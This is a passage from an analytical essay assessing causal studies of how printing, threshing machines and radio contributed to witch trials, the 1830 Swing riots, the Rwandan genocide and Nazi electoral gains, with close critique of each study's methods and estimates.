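For the method to work, a printer's death must also have affected religion only through competition, but some printers campaigned for reform themselves. In Zürich, the campaign began when a printer and his workers broke the Lenten fast in front of Zwingli, who then defended them in a sermon that soon circulated as a pamphlet. The death of a printer like him would have removed an activist as well as a competitor. There were also only 55 printing cities, half of which had no more than two firms, so a few deaths could determine the result.

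Rubin asks what would have happened in a city without a press, while Dittmar and Seabold ask what would have happened with fewer firms or fewer Protestant pamphlets. Their results suggest that the technology alone didn't determine what people read, since a press controlled by one cautious firm did less to help Luther than several competing presses. They don't estimate how much of the Reformation would have happened without printing, and reform laws, like confession, don't measure violence.

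### Witch trials

The study that comes closest to examining violence is about witch trials. From the fifteenth to the seventeenth century, courts in central Europe tried and executed large numbers of people for witchcraft. Belief in harmful magic was much older, but the theory that witches were part of an organized conspiracy with the devil was newer, as were instructions for finding and convicting them. Printed manuals spread both the theory and the instructions. The best known was the *Malleus Maleficarum*, or "Hammer of Witches", first published in the 1480s.

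Kerice Doten-Snitker, Steven Pfaff and Yuan Hsiao (2024), in *Ideational Diffusion and the Great Witch Hunt in Central Europe*, compared the dates of witch trials in 553 cities with the dates of new editions of witch-hunting manuals and of trials in nearby cities. Trials tended to follow both. They interpret this as an idea spreading in two stages, with print making the theory of witchcraft available and nearby trials showing cities how to put it into practice.

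The timing is informative because the manuals could not have started the trials if editions had generally come out after them. But the order of events is weaker evidence here than in the study of printers' deaths, because printers decided when to publish. Suppose fear of witches grows in a region after two failed harvests. A printer responds by reissuing a manual the next spring, and the courts, which are slower, hold their first trials in the autumn. The edition comes before the trials, as the theory predicts, but prior fear would be a confounder, and the same trials might have taken place without the edition.

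Nearby trials raise the problem of resemblance again. Two neighbouring cities may hold trials one after the other because the second copied the first, or because they share a prince, a travelling judge or a run of cold summers. Even dozens of such pairs would not distinguish copying from a shared cause if the harvest failed in one valley a year before the next.

It is also hard to tell which cities an edition reached, because a judge could own a copy printed far away and decades earlier. If nearly every court had access to a manual by 1550, later editions would be better evidence of demand for manuals than of exposure to them.

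A stronger test would need editions whose timing was unrelated to the fear of witches. Printers' deaths might provide some. If a printer died with a manual half set in type, and trials in the area then came later or were fewer than in places where a similar edition appeared on schedule, it would be much harder to explain the difference by harvests.

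## Threshing machines and the English riots of 1830

Besides spreading ideas, as a press can, technology can cause unrest by taking away people's work, whatever they read or believe. *Rage against the Machines* (Caprettini and Voth, 2020) is the best-known attempt to measure this displacement effect, and it studies the Captain Swing riots in England. The riots began in Kent in August 1830, peaked in late November and had mostly ended by the following March. Farm labourers burned barns and hayricks, demanded higher wages, and sent threatening letters signed in the name of a fictional Captain Swing. They attacked 514 threshing machines in the second half of 1830.

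Threshing loosens grain from its husk. Labourers did it by hand in winter, when farms had little other work, and it provided up to half of their winter income. With a horse-powered machine, each worker could thresh about five times as much. Unemployment figures for 574 parishes, from a few years after the riots, are consistent with machines taking this work away. Unemployment was on average 5.5 percentage points higher in winter than in summer, and the gap was about 2 points wider for each machine known to have been in the parish.

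Labourers had reasons to riot besides threshing machines. The harvest of 1829 had failed, and news had arrived of revolutions in France and Belgium. For decades landowners had been enclosing common land, where poor families used to keep a cow or a few sheep. If farmers bought machines mainly in places where labourers were already worse off, the machines could appear to have caused riots that would have happened anyway.

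### Counting machines and riots

No one kept a register of threshing machines, so Caprettini and Voth searched 60 regional newspapers from 1800 to July 1830 for advertisements that mentioned one. Most were for farms on sale or to let with a machine among their assets, and one manufacturer had printed a list of his customers. They found 549 advertisements from 466 parishes and added machines described in government-sponsored surveys of farming. For the riots, they used a database that local historians had compiled from court records and newspapers, and counted the incidents in each parish up to the end of 1832. Most labourers rioted close to home, so a parish's riots can reasonably be matched with its own machines.

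The sample covers 9,674 parishes in England and Wales, with about 600 recorded machines and 3,000 riots. At least one riot occurred in 26.1% of the parishes with a recorded machine, compared with 13.6% of the others. Caprettini and Voth controlled for population density, the share of workers in agriculture, the ratio of men to women, and the distances to the nearest newspaper town and to Elham, where the first riot took place. With these controls, each additional machine was associated with 0.39 more riots, more than the average of 0.31 riots per parish.

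Only a quarter of those additional riots were attacks on threshing machines. The rest were arson, threatening letters and other protests, which could have happened in a parish without a machine. Because machine-breaking can happen only where there are machines, a link with machine-breaking alone would have been little evidence about wider unrest.

Farmers may have avoided machines where they feared trouble, which would make the comparison understate the effect. Differences that Caprettini and Voth could not measure may also have produced some of the association. They calculate that these differences would have to be 55% as closely tied to machine adoption as the measured ones to account for the whole result, and they consider this high. Researchers who use this test usually look for at least 100%.

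Caprettini and Voth also follow the same parishes over time in the appendix to their 2019 manuscript of *Rage Against the Machines*, counting only arson and attacks on machines. Parishes with machines had no more unrest than others in the first two decades of the century. They had more in the 1820s, and the difference was somewhat larger in 1830–32. Permanent differences between parishes can't explain this change. Unrest may have grown because machines were displacing more labourers, or because conditions in those parishes were getting worse for another reason.

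### Soil as an instrument

Caprettini and Voth use the share of a parish's land with heavy, clay-rich soil as an instrument for the adoption of threshing machines. Early machines were profitable only for wheat, since oats and barley were cheaper to thresh by hand. British clay held water and was hard to work, so farmers preferred to sow wheat on lighter land. Parishes with more heavy soil should therefore have had fewer machines. The soil data come from a modern geological map, but farming is unlikely to have changed the underlying material in two centuries.

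Other things equal, a parish with only heavy soil had 0.034 fewer recorded machines than a parish with none, and 0.218 fewer riots. Dividing the second figure by the first gives 6.4 riots per machine. The table compares this with the ordinary estimate, and shows what happens when Caprettini and Voth compare parishes only within the same large region or the same county:

| | Controls only | Within regions | Within counties |
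|---|---|---|---|
| Riots per machine, ordinary estimate | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.32 |
| Riots per machine, with soil as instrument | 6.4 | 6.6 | 4.4 |
| F-statistic of the first stage | 17.7 | 15.9 | 9.3 |

The instrumental-variable estimate is about 14 to 19 times larger than the ordinary one. Caprettini and Voth offer several reasons why the ordinary estimate might be too low, including farmers' caution and the many machines that were never advertised. Rioters attacked threshing machines in 320 parishes, but machines had been advertised in only 36 of them. Many parishes counted as having no machine must therefore have had one.

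Missing machines also distort the instrumental estimate, but in the other direction. Suppose the records include one machine in nine, roughly the proportion among the attacked parishes. The gap of 0.034 recorded machines would then correspond to about 0.3 real ones, and each real machine would have caused about 0.7 riots, rather than the six or seven estimated per recorded machine.

A harder problem is that, at 6.4 riots each, the 600 recorded machines would have caused about 3,800 riots, but only 3,000 took place. Unrecorded machines cannot explain the excess, because nine times as many machines with a ninth of the effect each would give the same total. By the ordinary estimate, the recorded machines caused only about 230 riots, or 8% of those that took place.

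The excessive total comes from a pattern in the raw figures. Parishes with only heavy soil had about half as many machines as parishes with none, and about half as many riots. If machines had caused only some of the riots, halving the machines should have reduced riots by less than half.

Chance could account for the excess, since the margin of error around 6.4 runs from about 3 to 9.5. The estimate is also a local effect, reflecting machines that farmers bought only because their soil suited wheat, and these may have caused more unrest than machines they would have bought anywhere. Finally, soil may have affected riots by some route other than machines, which would violate the exclusion restriction.

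### What else soil might do

Soil affects which crops farmers grow, and the crops affect how many people they hire, in which months and at what wage. Wheat parishes may have had larger farms and more landless labourers, and may have suffered more from the failed harvest. Any of these differences could have led to riots even without threshing machines.

Caprettini and Voth found no significant difference between heavy-soil parishes and others in population density, occupations, the ratio of men to women, spending on poor relief, or the share of farmland under cereals. This makes some alternative explanations less likely, but the comparison does not include wages or enclosure, and the figures on poor relief cover only 1,251 parishes. The instrument also works by shifting land between wheat and other cereals, so comparing the total share under cereals would not show whether growing wheat rather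 than oats affected labourers in ways unrelated to threshing.

Caprettini and Voth also ran a placebo test on earlier unrest. If soil caused riots by some route other than threshing machines, it should have predicted unrest before the machines spread. They searched newspapers from 1750 to 1829, found 610 cases of arson and 69 attacks on machines, and saw no significant relationship with soil in any decade. But about five in six of these incidents date from the 1820s, when many farms already had machines. The test would have been cleanest in the earlier decades, but almost no unrest was recorded then. The test also could not detect anything specific to 1830, such as a bad harvest that hit wheat-growing parishes hardest.

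The comparison within counties is more worrying. It reduces the relationship between soil and riots by more than 40%, from 0.214 to 0.122, but the relationship between soil and machines by only about 15%. If soil affected riots only through machines, both relationships should have shrunk by similar proportions, apart from sampling error. The gap suggests that broad differences between counties, and not only machines, contributed to the larger estimates.

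Caprettini and Voth accept that soil may have affected riots by routes other than threshing machines, which would violate the exclusion restriction. They calculate that these routes would have to account for 74 to 78% of the relationship between soil and riots before the effect of machines lost statistical significance, and they think this unlikely. The percentages assume that parishes are independent observations once measured differences are accounted for.

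### Neighbouring parishes

Spatial autocorrelation is a concern here, as it was for the printing press. The appendix reports standard errors that allow for correlation between parishes up to 100 kilometres apart. With these, the ordinary estimate remains clearly significant, at more than three times its standard error. The instrumental estimate is just over twice its standard error, and this falls to 1.7 times when the only control is population density. The appendix text describes all the estimates as significant at the 2.8% level or better, which does not match its table.

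The wider margins of error weaken the first stage most, lowering its F-statistic from between 16 and 18 to roughly 4 to 6, well below even the old threshold of 10. The relationship between soil and riots remains clear, at about four times its standard error. But the effect of machines would now lose significance if about half of that relationship came from other routes, down from about three quarters.

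Conley and Kelly's remedy is stricter than any of these corrections. Anyone could apply it, since Caprettini and Voth published their data and code in 2020. However, there seems to be no published replication or detailed critique of their result.

Another check addresses geography more directly by matching each parish that had a machine with the nearest parishes that had none in the records. The parishes with machines had about 0.4 more riots, close to the ordinary estimate, even when matched parishes had to be in the same county. This rules out broad regional patterns as the explanation, but not differences between neighbouring villages.

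Riots also spread from parish to parish. Aidt and Leon-Ablan (2021), in *The Interaction of Structural Factors and Diffusion in Social Unrest*, estimate that each riot led to 3.15 more elsewhere, on average. Leon-Ablan, Aidt and Satchell (2021), in *The Social Dynamics of Collective Action*, found that news of the riots travelled through personal and trade contacts rather than through newspapers or coaches. If a machine provoked a riot in one village and the next village copied it, a comparison of the two would miss part of the machine's effect. Multiplying the 8% from the ordinary estimate by 4.15 to include the later riots would raise the share of riots attributable to the machines to about a third.

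That figure is only a rough illustration. Aidt and Leon-Ablan don't include threshing machines among the causes they consider, so some of the spread they measure may be neighbouring parishes reacting to their own machines. The ordinary estimate may already include some riots that spread locally. The evidence that machines raised unrest is fairly strong because it doesn't depend on the instrument alone, but estimates of the share of unrest they caused range from under 10% to more than 100%.

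### Enclosure and other jobs

Machines had a larger effect in parishes where more common land had been enclosed. Caprettini and Voth divided the parishes for which they had data into two halves by the extent of enclosure. Each recorded machine was associated with 0.62 additional riots in the more enclosed half and 0.22 in the less enclosed half. Families that had lost their grazing land had little to fall back on when they also lost their winter threshing work.

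About 0.4 of the 0.62 riots seem to have needed both a machine and extensive enclosure. As in the earlier example of causes that need each other, there is no single correct way to divide these riots between the two causes.

Aidt and Leon-Ablan's results are consistent with this. They found that enclosure was not associated with more riots overall, but that riots spread more readily into enclosed parishes. People may have had the same grievance without acting on it until a threshing machine or a riot nearby prompted them.

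The availability of other work mattered in a similar way. Caprettini and Voth measured each parish's distance from the nearest of 15 manufacturing centres. In the more distant half, a machine was associated with 0.54 additional riots, compared with 0.17 in the nearer half. They suggest that labourers near a growing town could leave instead of rioting. Alternatively, those who stayed may already have been better off. Aidt and Leon (2018), in *Structural factors or contagion?*, cite a contemporary division of England into a higher-wage north and a lower-wage south, and many of the manufacturing centres were in the north.

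Both contrasts are statistically significant, but they come from ordinary comparisons because the instrument is too weak to use in half the sample. Caprettini and Voth call them suggestive. Enclosed parishes may also have differed from others in farm size or in how completely newspapers recorded their machines.

In an interview with the American Economic Association, Voth drew the lesson that societies need welfare systems to compensate people who lose work to machines, whether threshers or robots. The study does not test this, though such systems may be good policy. England already had poor relief, which was itself one of the rioters' grievances, and the records are too sparse to show whether parishes with more generous relief had fewer riots.

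Threshing was also an unusually severe case of displacement. Farm labourers were the largest occupational group in most English counties, and the machines removed their main source of income for several months of the year. Horses, women and boys did most of the new work. Caprettini and Voth contrast this with the slower loss of jobs among telephone operators and secretaries, who were a much smaller share of the workforce. Whether AI's effect on employment will resemble either case depends on how quickly it displaces people and what other work they can find.

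## Hate radio in the Rwandan genocide

During the Rwandan genocide of 1994, a popular radio station urged its listeners to kill members of the Tutsi minority. The government was organizing the killing at the same time, in the middle of a civil war, so the effect of the broadcasts on the violence is no easier to measure than that of threshing machines, although the link looks more direct.

Tutsi made up about 10% of Rwanda's population, and most other Rwandans were Hutu. Ethnic violence after independence in 1962 drove hundreds of thousands of Tutsi abroad, and in 1990 a rebel army of refugees, the Rwandan Patriotic Front, invaded from Uganda. The government and the rebels signed a peace agreement in 1993, but on 6 April 1994 attackers shot down the plane carrying the Hutu president, Juvénal Habyarimana. Hutu extremists took over the government within days and set out to exterminate the Tutsi.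 Soldiers, militias and ordinary civilians killed between 500,000 and a million people before the rebels won the war in July.

Hutu hardliners had launched the station, Radio Télévision Libre des Mille Collines or RTLM, in July 1993. Music, gossip and phone-in shows soon made it the most popular in the country, and radio was most people's only source of news. After the president's death, its presenters called for the extermination of the Tutsi, referred to them as cockroaches, and sometimes announced where particular people could be found. They also made clear that the new government would not punish killers, and that Hutu who refused to join in would count as accomplices of the enemy. The commander of the UN peacekeepers urged other countries to jam the signal, but American officials decided against it. In 2003 an international tribunal convicted the station's founders.

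### Hills that block the signal

Yanagizawa-Drott (2014), in *Propaganda and Conflict*, used Rwanda's hills to separate RTLM's influence from that of the war and the government. The station had a 1,000-watt transmitter on Mount Muhe, in the north-west, and a 100-watt one in the capital, Kigali. A hill can block the signal to one village while another at the same distance from the transmitter receives it clearly. There are no records of which villages could receive RTLM in 1994, so Yanagizawa-Drott predicted reception from the transmitters' specifications and a digital map of the terrain, using software that radio engineers use. The software estimates the signal for squares of 90 by 90 metres. Coverage, the share of a village's area where an ordinary receiver would have worked, averaged 18.5%.

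Directly comparing villages with good and bad coverage would be misleading. The transmitter on Mount Muhe was in a heavily Hutu region in the north that was the political base of leading extremists, who may have chosen the site for that reason. The bias would probably hide an effect of the station, because the north had fewer Tutsi to attack and the rebels advanced from there.

Yanagizawa-Drott held constant each village's distance from the transmitter, latitude, longitude, average altitude and variation in altitude. He compared villages only within the same commune, an administrative district with about eight villages in his data. The remaining differences in coverage depend mostly on whether a hill happens to stand between the village and the transmitter. Hills are a better source of variation than distance from Mainz because they can make coverage change abruptly from one village to the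 next. His margins of error allow for similarities between villages up to 50 kilometres apart, and the results hold when he extends this to 100.

He found no relationship between the remaining variation in coverage and a village's population, population density, slope direction, or distance from towns, roads and the border. But he could not check the most important characteristic, the number of Tutsi in each village, because his census data give ethnicity only for whole communes. If Tutsi families within a commune tended to live where reception was better, those places would have had more killing even without the station.

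No reliable nationwide count of deaths by village exists, so Yanagizawa-Drott measured participation using prosecutions in the *gacaca* courts, local courts that the government set up after the genocide. About 77,000 people faced charges of planning, leading or joining organized attacks, which he calls militia violence. Another 433,000 faced charges as ordinary civilians. These labels are approximate. The first category also included people accused of rape, according to *Did Radio RTLM Really Contribute Meaningfully to the Rwandan Genocide?* (Danning, 2018).

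### Effects within and between villages

Full coverage of a village, compared with none, was associated with 62 to 69% more prosecutions. Few villages had close to full coverage, so a more realistic comparison is a difference of one standard deviation, about 22 percentage points. That difference was associated with 12 to 13% more prosecutions overall, 13 to 14% more for militia violence and 10 to 11% more for violence by civilians. The civilian result is significant only at the 10% level, and the data cannot show whether the two effects differ.

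Yanagizawa-Drott also looked for spillovers by measuring the share of people within 10 kilometres of a village who lived in areas with coverage. When this share was 18 percentage points (one standard deviation) higher, militia prosecutions in the village were 48% higher. The estimate hardly changes when he holds the village's own coverage constant. Coverage between 10 and 20 kilometres away made no detectable difference, and he found no clear spillovers for civilian violence.

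The spillover was larger than the direct effect partly because the surrounding area held about twenty times as many people as the village. Per additional person with reception, the spillover was about a fifth as strong as the effect within the village. In interviews, some killers described militia reinforcements who arrived by car from the surrounding area to lead bigger attacks and pressure locals, suggesting how the spillover may have worked.

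Errors in predicted coverage could create a false spillover, because nearby coverage also helps predict a village's true reception. Yanagizawa-Drott calculates that errors of a realistic size would explain only about a thirteenth of the estimate. A more serious weakness is that he had little variation to use. A village's commune, terrain, position and own coverage together account for about 96% of the variation in nearby coverage, and the typical remaining difference is only about 4 percentage points. He infers from these small differences what would have happened if neighbouring villages had had no coverage.

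### From coefficients to 51,000 people

To estimate how many people took part because of RTLM, Yanagizawa-Drott calculated how many would have done so if every village's coverage had been zero. The regressions use logarithms, so coverage raises prosecutions by a proportion rather than a fixed number. For civilians the coefficient is 0.418, which gives:

civilians without RTLM = civilians prosecuted × e^(−0.418 × coverage)

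Suppose half of a village had coverage and 100 of its civilians were later prosecuted. The multiplier is e^−0.209, or about 0.81, so 81 of them would have taken part without the station and 19 took part because of it.

For militias there are two coefficients, 0.505 for the village's own coverage and 2.04 for coverage within 10 kilometres:

militia members without RTLM = militia members prosecuted × e^(−0.505 × own coverage − 2.04 × nearby coverage)

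If half of a village and 30% of the people nearby had coverage, only 42 of every 100 militia members who took part would have done so without the station. The figure would be 78 if we counted only the effect of the village's own coverage.

Yanagizawa-Drott applied these formulas to each of the 1,065 villages in his data, added up the results and scaled them up to the whole country. He did this 500 times, each time drawing new coefficients at random from within their margins of error, and averaged the totals:

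| | People prosecuted | Estimate without RTLM | Attributed to RTLM | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Militias, own coverage only | 77,269 | 71,311 | 5,958 | 7.7% |
| Militias, with spillovers | 77,269 | 54,841 | 22,428 | 29.0% |
| Civilians | 432,557 | 404,240 | 28,317 | 6.5% |
| Total, with spillovers | 509,826 | 459,111 | 50,715 | 9.9% |

Spillovers account for about 16,000 of the 22,000 militia members in the third column. Dividing the total of about 51,000 by the 510,000 people prosecuted gives an attributable share of roughly 10%.

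This figure is much less certain than its frequent citation suggests. The standard deviation across the 500 repetitions was about 21,000 people. Even if every assumption behind the calculation is correct, a conventional 95% range would run from about 9,000 to 93,000 people, or 2% to 18% of participants.

The estimate assumes that RTLM had no effect on villages that neither had coverage nor were near places that did. If the broadcasts emboldened the officials who ran the campaign from Kigali, or if news of them travelled further than 10 kilometres, the true number is higher. Comparing villages within the same commune cannot detect an influence that reached all of them equally.

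The calculation also sets spillovers among civilians to zero because the estimate, though positive, was very imprecise and not statistically significant. Using the estimate itself would roughly double the number of civilians attributed to the station, while using the lower end of its margin of error would more than cancel the direct effect.

The number could also be too high, because the calculation assumes that nothing would have taken RTLM's place. Yanagizawa-Drott acknowledges that political leaders might have responded to the station's absence, perhaps by broadcasting the same message on another station or sending more organizers into the villages. The number is also not an estimate of what jamming the signal in April 1994 would have achieved, because people had already been listening for nine months.

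People often convert the 10% estimate into about 50,000 deaths. This assumes that deaths were proportional to prosecutions, which Yanagizawa-Drott himself calls speculative. Militia members probably killed far more people each than civilians did. If militias caused three quarters of the deaths, applying the 29% estimate to those deaths and the 6.5% estimate to the rest would attribute about 23% of all deaths, or well over 100,000, to the station.

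### Uneven prosecutions

If courts prosecuted more thoroughly in some villages than in others, the study could have found an effect where none existed. But the most obvious distortion would hide an effect, because where the station caused more killing, fewer Tutsi survived to testify and a smaller proportion of the killers would have faced trial.

The distortion could create an apparent effect only if villages that had been able to hear RTLM prosecuted more people for some unrelated reason. RTLM could not have encouraged witnesses to testify, because it had gone off the air. But Radio Rwanda, the state station, continued under the new Tutsi-led government and might have encouraged them. If the same villages received both stations well, Radio Rwanda's influence on the courts could be mistaken for RTLM's influence on the killing.

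Yanagizawa-Drott used Radio Rwanda's coverage, which was unrelated to RTLM's once he applied the controls, as a placebo test. It had no significant effect on prosecutions. The test is informative only for militia violence, where the margin of error with all controls included rules out an effect as large as RTLM's. For civilian violence, the data are compatible with Radio Rwanda having had just as large an effect as RTLM.

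He also used a household survey from 1999 and 2000, in which women in 332 villages reported how many of their children had died. Deaths were higher where RTLM's coverage was better, but only in households that had lived in the same village during the genocide. The difference was mainly in deaths of sons, which is consistent with the killers having targeted males more often. The survey doesn't separate genocide deaths from others, and it omits families in which no one survived. But it doesn't depend on the courts, so it is the best evidence that the effect is real.

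Danning points out that the *gacaca* courts tried people where they had committed the crime, not where they lived. A militia member who heard a broadcast at home and killed someone in the next village would be counted in the village where the killing happened. Some of the apparent spillover may therefore come from listeners who travelled rather than from new recruits. This would change the split between direct effects and spillovers without casting doubt on the station's overall effect.

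### Coverage and listening

Danning's main objection is that coverage is a poor measure of who heard the station. Studies from Zambia and Kenya describe people carrying portable radios to the fields and listening together in bars and markets, and some evidence suggests similar habits in Rwanda. In one commune, the village of Vumbi had about 5% coverage and Kibingo 13%, but people from both may have heard the same amount of RTLM if they spent their days on high fields with good reception. Others heard about the broadcasts second-hand. Danning cites Li's (2004) account, in *Echoes of violence*, of a militia member who spent his mornings listening to a radio on the roof of his shop, then climbed down to tell people what he had heard.

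The power of the main transmitter, on Mount Muhe, is also in dispute. Yanagizawa-Drott used official specifications that put it at 1,000 watts, but a radio technician told the tribunal that it was weaker than the 100-watt transmitter in Kigali, as Straus notes in *Rwanda and RTLM Radio Media Effects*. If the technician was right, many villages in the north-west had less coverage than Yanagizawa-Drott assumed.

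Such errors would usually make the station's effect look smaller than it was. If people in villages without coverage heard RTLM anyway, the comparison resembles a drug trial in which some of the control group obtained the drug. An error related to the terrain, however, could bias the result in either direction. A government programme had encouraged rural families to settle on hillsides or in valley bottoms, and the steepness of the land may have influenced both where they chose to settle and the predicted signal.

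Danning also finds it suspicious that 34% of households owned a radio although only 19.8% of the population had RTLM reception. But the ownership figure comes from the 1991 census, two years before RTLM existed. People had bought those radios to listen to other stations, especially Radio Rwanda, whose signal covered 86% of the average village in 1994.

For his statistical test, he fitted Yanagizawa-Drott's model to three quarters of the villages and used it to predict prosecutions in the rest, with and without RTLM coverage as a variable. Given two villages, the model correctly identified the one with more prosecutions 64.4% of the time with coverage included and 64.5% of the time without it. Including coverage did not improve predictions of militia violence either, and it made no significant difference to predictions of violence by civilians.

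Danning takes this as a sign that something is wrong with the measure, but a real effect of this size could easily fail his test. The number of people prosecuted averaged 389 per village with a standard deviation of 329, so a factor that typically changes it by 12% will rarely change which of two villages had more people prosecuted. The test does show that other factors explain most of the differences between villages, as a 10% share also implies.

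A 2017 study by Hollie Nyseth Brehm, which Danning cites, compared whole communes and found no significant link between radio coverage and killing. Communes near the main transmitter, however, also differed from the rest in politics, in the number of Tutsi and in how soon the rebels arrived. Using variation in reception caused by hills was meant to avoid this confounding.

### The wider violence

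Straus disputes the popular view that RTLM was the main driver of the genocide. In 2002 he surveyed a random sample of 210 convicted perpetrators who had confessed, in 15 prisons. Of those who answered the question, about 85% said that radio had not led them to take part, and none named it as the most important reason. Most had joined after an official, a local notable or a group of violent men approached them in person.

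This is compatible with Yanagizawa-Drott's estimate. The other 15% said that radio did lead them to take part. They tended to be more violent and to lead attacks more often, which fits the larger effect on militias, though Straus cautions that the most violent men may simply have been drawn to the station. Also, if a broadcast prompted a militia leader to recruit a man at a market, that man could truthfully say that radio had not led him to take part, but Yanagizawa-Drott's method would count him among those who took part because of RTLM.

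Straus also argues that the timing of the killing does not match the broadcasts. The killing began early in many places that RTLM probably didn't reach, and most of it was over by mid-May, before the most inflammatory broadcasts on record. The early killing in those places is strong evidence against the idea that the station started the genocide throughout the country. The argument about the later broadcasts rests on few recordings. Only four of the 34 broadcasts with tribunal transcripts are known to date from the first month of the genocide, and eleven have no date.

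Straus attributes the genocide mainly to the civil war after the president's assassination, a state able to mobilize people in every locality, and a long history of dividing them by ethnicity. He argues that radio had "marginal and conditional" effects, such as encouraging hardliners and showing who was in power. He held the same view in a later version of his article, *What is the Relationship Between Hate Radio and Violence?* (2019), five years after Yanagizawa-Drott's study appeared.

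Straus's argument concerns how to interpret the effect, and comparing places where hills blocked the radio signal with places where they didn't can't resolve it, for the reason Good Authority gave. Most of the 51,000 people whose participation is attributed to the broadcasts would probably not have killed anyone without the war, the militias and the government's urging, so the conflict's share is more than the remaining 90%.

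Whether 10% is marginal depends partly on how the word is used, but 29% of militia participation is hard to call marginal. The 29% figure depends heavily on the spillover estimate, though, and falls to under 8% without spillovers.

Yanagizawa-Drott's results support Straus's view that the effect depended on local conditions. The effect was about half as strong in communes where the share of Hutu household heads with some primary education was 6 percentage points higher. Educated people may have had access to newspapers with other views, though better-educated communes could also differ in ways his controls for wealth and other characteristics missed. Among civilians, the effect was also weaker where Tutsi made up a larger share of the population, perhaps because attacking them seemed more dangerous.

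### Later broadcasts against ethnic division

After the genocide, the new government used Radio Rwanda to promote a shared national identity. *Erasing Ethnicity?* (Blouin and Mukand, 2019) studied the effect among 438 people from 52 villages, again using differences in reception caused by the hills. Asking Rwandans about their ethnicity is generally forbidden, so the study used indirect measures. In one test, people saw photographs of four Hutu and four Tutsi men, each paired with a neutral statement, and later had to remember which man went with which statement. Someone who thinks in ethnic terms will tend to confuse one Tutsi with another, rather than with a Hutu. In villages without a good Radio Rwanda signal, about 86% of the mistakes were between men of the same ethnicity. In villages with a good signal, that share was 10 to 13 percentage points lower, and people were 15 to 17 points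 more likely to choose a partner from the other group for a shared task.

People might have been hiding their real attitudes, since the government punishes expressions of ethnic hostility. To test this, Blouin and Mukand had people play a game in which they could entrust money to a partner, and made some of the decisions public. People in villages without a signal offered over 25% more when others could see their decision, while public and private offers were similar in villages with a signal, which suggests that attitudes there had really changed.

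The study also provides some evidence on listening, which Danning found missing for 1994. In a follow-up survey of 154 participants, those in villages with a signal were about 40 percentage points more likely to listen to Radio Rwanda regularly. But Blouin and Mukand also cite a survey in which a fifth of Rwandans listened mainly outside their homes, as Danning suspected. Villages with a Radio Rwanda signal were also more likely to have been within RTLM's range in 1994, so the study has to control for the earlier broadcasts and for the number of genocide prosecutions. If its results are right, radio helped to reduce ethnic division in rural Rwanda twenty years after it had helped to recruit killers there.

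## Radio in Germany before and after the Nazis took power

German radio reversed its message about the Nazi Party within a few weeks, using the same transmitters, whereas the opposing messages about ethnicity in Rwanda came from two stations in different decades. The sudden change in Germany makes it easier to separate the effect of the broadcasts from other differences between places with good and bad reception.

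Germany had been a democracy, the Weimar Republic, since the end of the First World War. The state supervised radio from the start, and in the 1920s stations broadcast little politics. By the election of September 1930, the government was using them to broadcast news and speeches in its own favour and gave the Nazis hardly any airtime. On 30 January 1933, Adolf Hitler became chancellor and took control of the stations. They broadcast in his favour during the five weeks before the election of 5 March, the last in which other parties could compete. Franz von Papen, chancellor for part of 1932, spoke against the Nazis on the radio that year and mildly in favour of Hitler's government in 1933.

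### Signal strength and the change of message

*Radio and the Rise of The Nazis in Prewar Germany* (Adena, Enikolopov and colleagues, 2015) predicts signal strength in 959 districts from the transmitters' technical data, much as Yanagizawa-Drott did for Rwanda. Reception was best near large cities. A district's region, size, altitude and distance from a large city account for about 97% of the variation in signal strength that its known characteristics can explain. Its social makeup and its votes in 1924 add little, but signal strength still has a statistically detectable link with those earlier votes, so simply comparing districts with stronger and weaker signals would be unreliable.

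To combine reception with the dates of the changes in content, Adena and colleagues gave the broadcasts a score for each election. The score is 0 for 1928, when there was little politics on the air, −1 for 1930 and both elections of 1932, and +1 for March 1933. Leaving out the control variables, their model is:

Nazi vote share = district's usual level + national level at that election + β × signal strength × content score

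The first term absorbs every permanent difference between districts, and the second absorbs events that affected the whole country equally. The model also lets districts with different characteristics swing differently at each election. For example, if Catholic districts turned towards the Nazis in 1933 for reasons unrelated to radio, that would not distort β.

The estimate of β is 0.028 percentage points per decibel, four times its standard error. A signal 10 decibels stronger, which means ten times the power, therefore went with a Nazi vote 0.28 points lower when the broadcasts opposed the party and 0.28 points higher when they supported it. The scoring forces these two effects to be the same size. Adena and colleagues also estimated them separately, using the change in the Nazi vote since the previous election:

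| Election | Broadcasts favoured | Effect of 10 decibels more signal | Effect of 10 more subscriptions per 100 households |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 1930 | Weimar government | −0.6 points | −3.5 points |
| March 1933 | Nazis | +0.4 points | +2.2 points |

The last column uses signal strength as an instrument for radio subscriptions. The first stage is fairly strong, with F-statistics of 50 for 1930 and 20 for 1933. The 1930 estimate is clearly different from zero, with a confidence interval of 1.6 to 5.3 points. The 1933 estimate is significant only at the 10% level, with a confidence interval from just below zero to 4.4 points.

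About a quarter of German households had a radio subscription in early 1933. If each 10 subscriptions per 100 households added 2.2 percentage points to the Nazi vote, radio added about 5.5 points nationally, or half of the party's gain of nearly 11 points since November. Given the margin of error in the 2.2-point estimate, radio could account for anything from none of the gain to all of it. The calculation also assumes that radio affected votes only through subscriptions, although people without one could listen with neighbours or to public loudspeakers.

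Other votes support the finding that radio worked against the Nazis before 1933. In 1929 the nationalist right, including the Nazis, forced a referendum against paying war reparations. A signal 10 decibels stronger was associated with a share of voters in favour that was 0.6 percentage points lower, though this is significant only at the 10% level. In the first round of the 1932 presidential election, the same difference in signal was associated with a share 0.5 points higher for the incumbent, Paul von Hindenburg. Hitler's share was lower by a similar amount, but chance could explain that difference.

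New and stronger transmitters also improved reception in some districts between 1930 and 1932. Where the signal improved by 10 decibels, the Nazi vote was 0.8 points lower than it would otherwise have been. This evidence is useful because it compares each district with itself over time. But when Adena and colleagues converted the improvement into subscriptions, one more subscription per hundred households appeared to lower the Nazi vote by 2.1 points. That is implausibly large, because one household in a hundred contains only about 1% of the voters. Better reception probably also affected people who already had a radio, in which case the conversion wrongly attributes changes in their votes to the new subscriptions. The margin of error is also wide, from 0.4 to 3.8 points.

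### What else changed in early 1933

Fixed differences between districts can't easily explain the reversal. Suppose districts with good reception had more factory workers, who were less attracted to the Nazis. The Nazi vote would have been lower there at every election, even without radio. If those workers were also becoming steadily more hostile to the party, it would have gained less there each time. Neither pattern would produce smaller Nazi gains in 1930 and larger ones in 1933. A confounder would have to be linked to reception and change direction at about the same time as the broadcasts did.

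At that time, Hitler's government also controlled much of the police, shut down opposition newspapers and meetings, and arrested thousands of Communists after a fire in the parliament building on 27 February. If repression was more effective near the large cities, where reception was best, it could have raised the Nazi vote there even if radio had no effect. Controlling for city size and distance reduces this problem, but can't remove differences in repression between districts that are similar on those measures.

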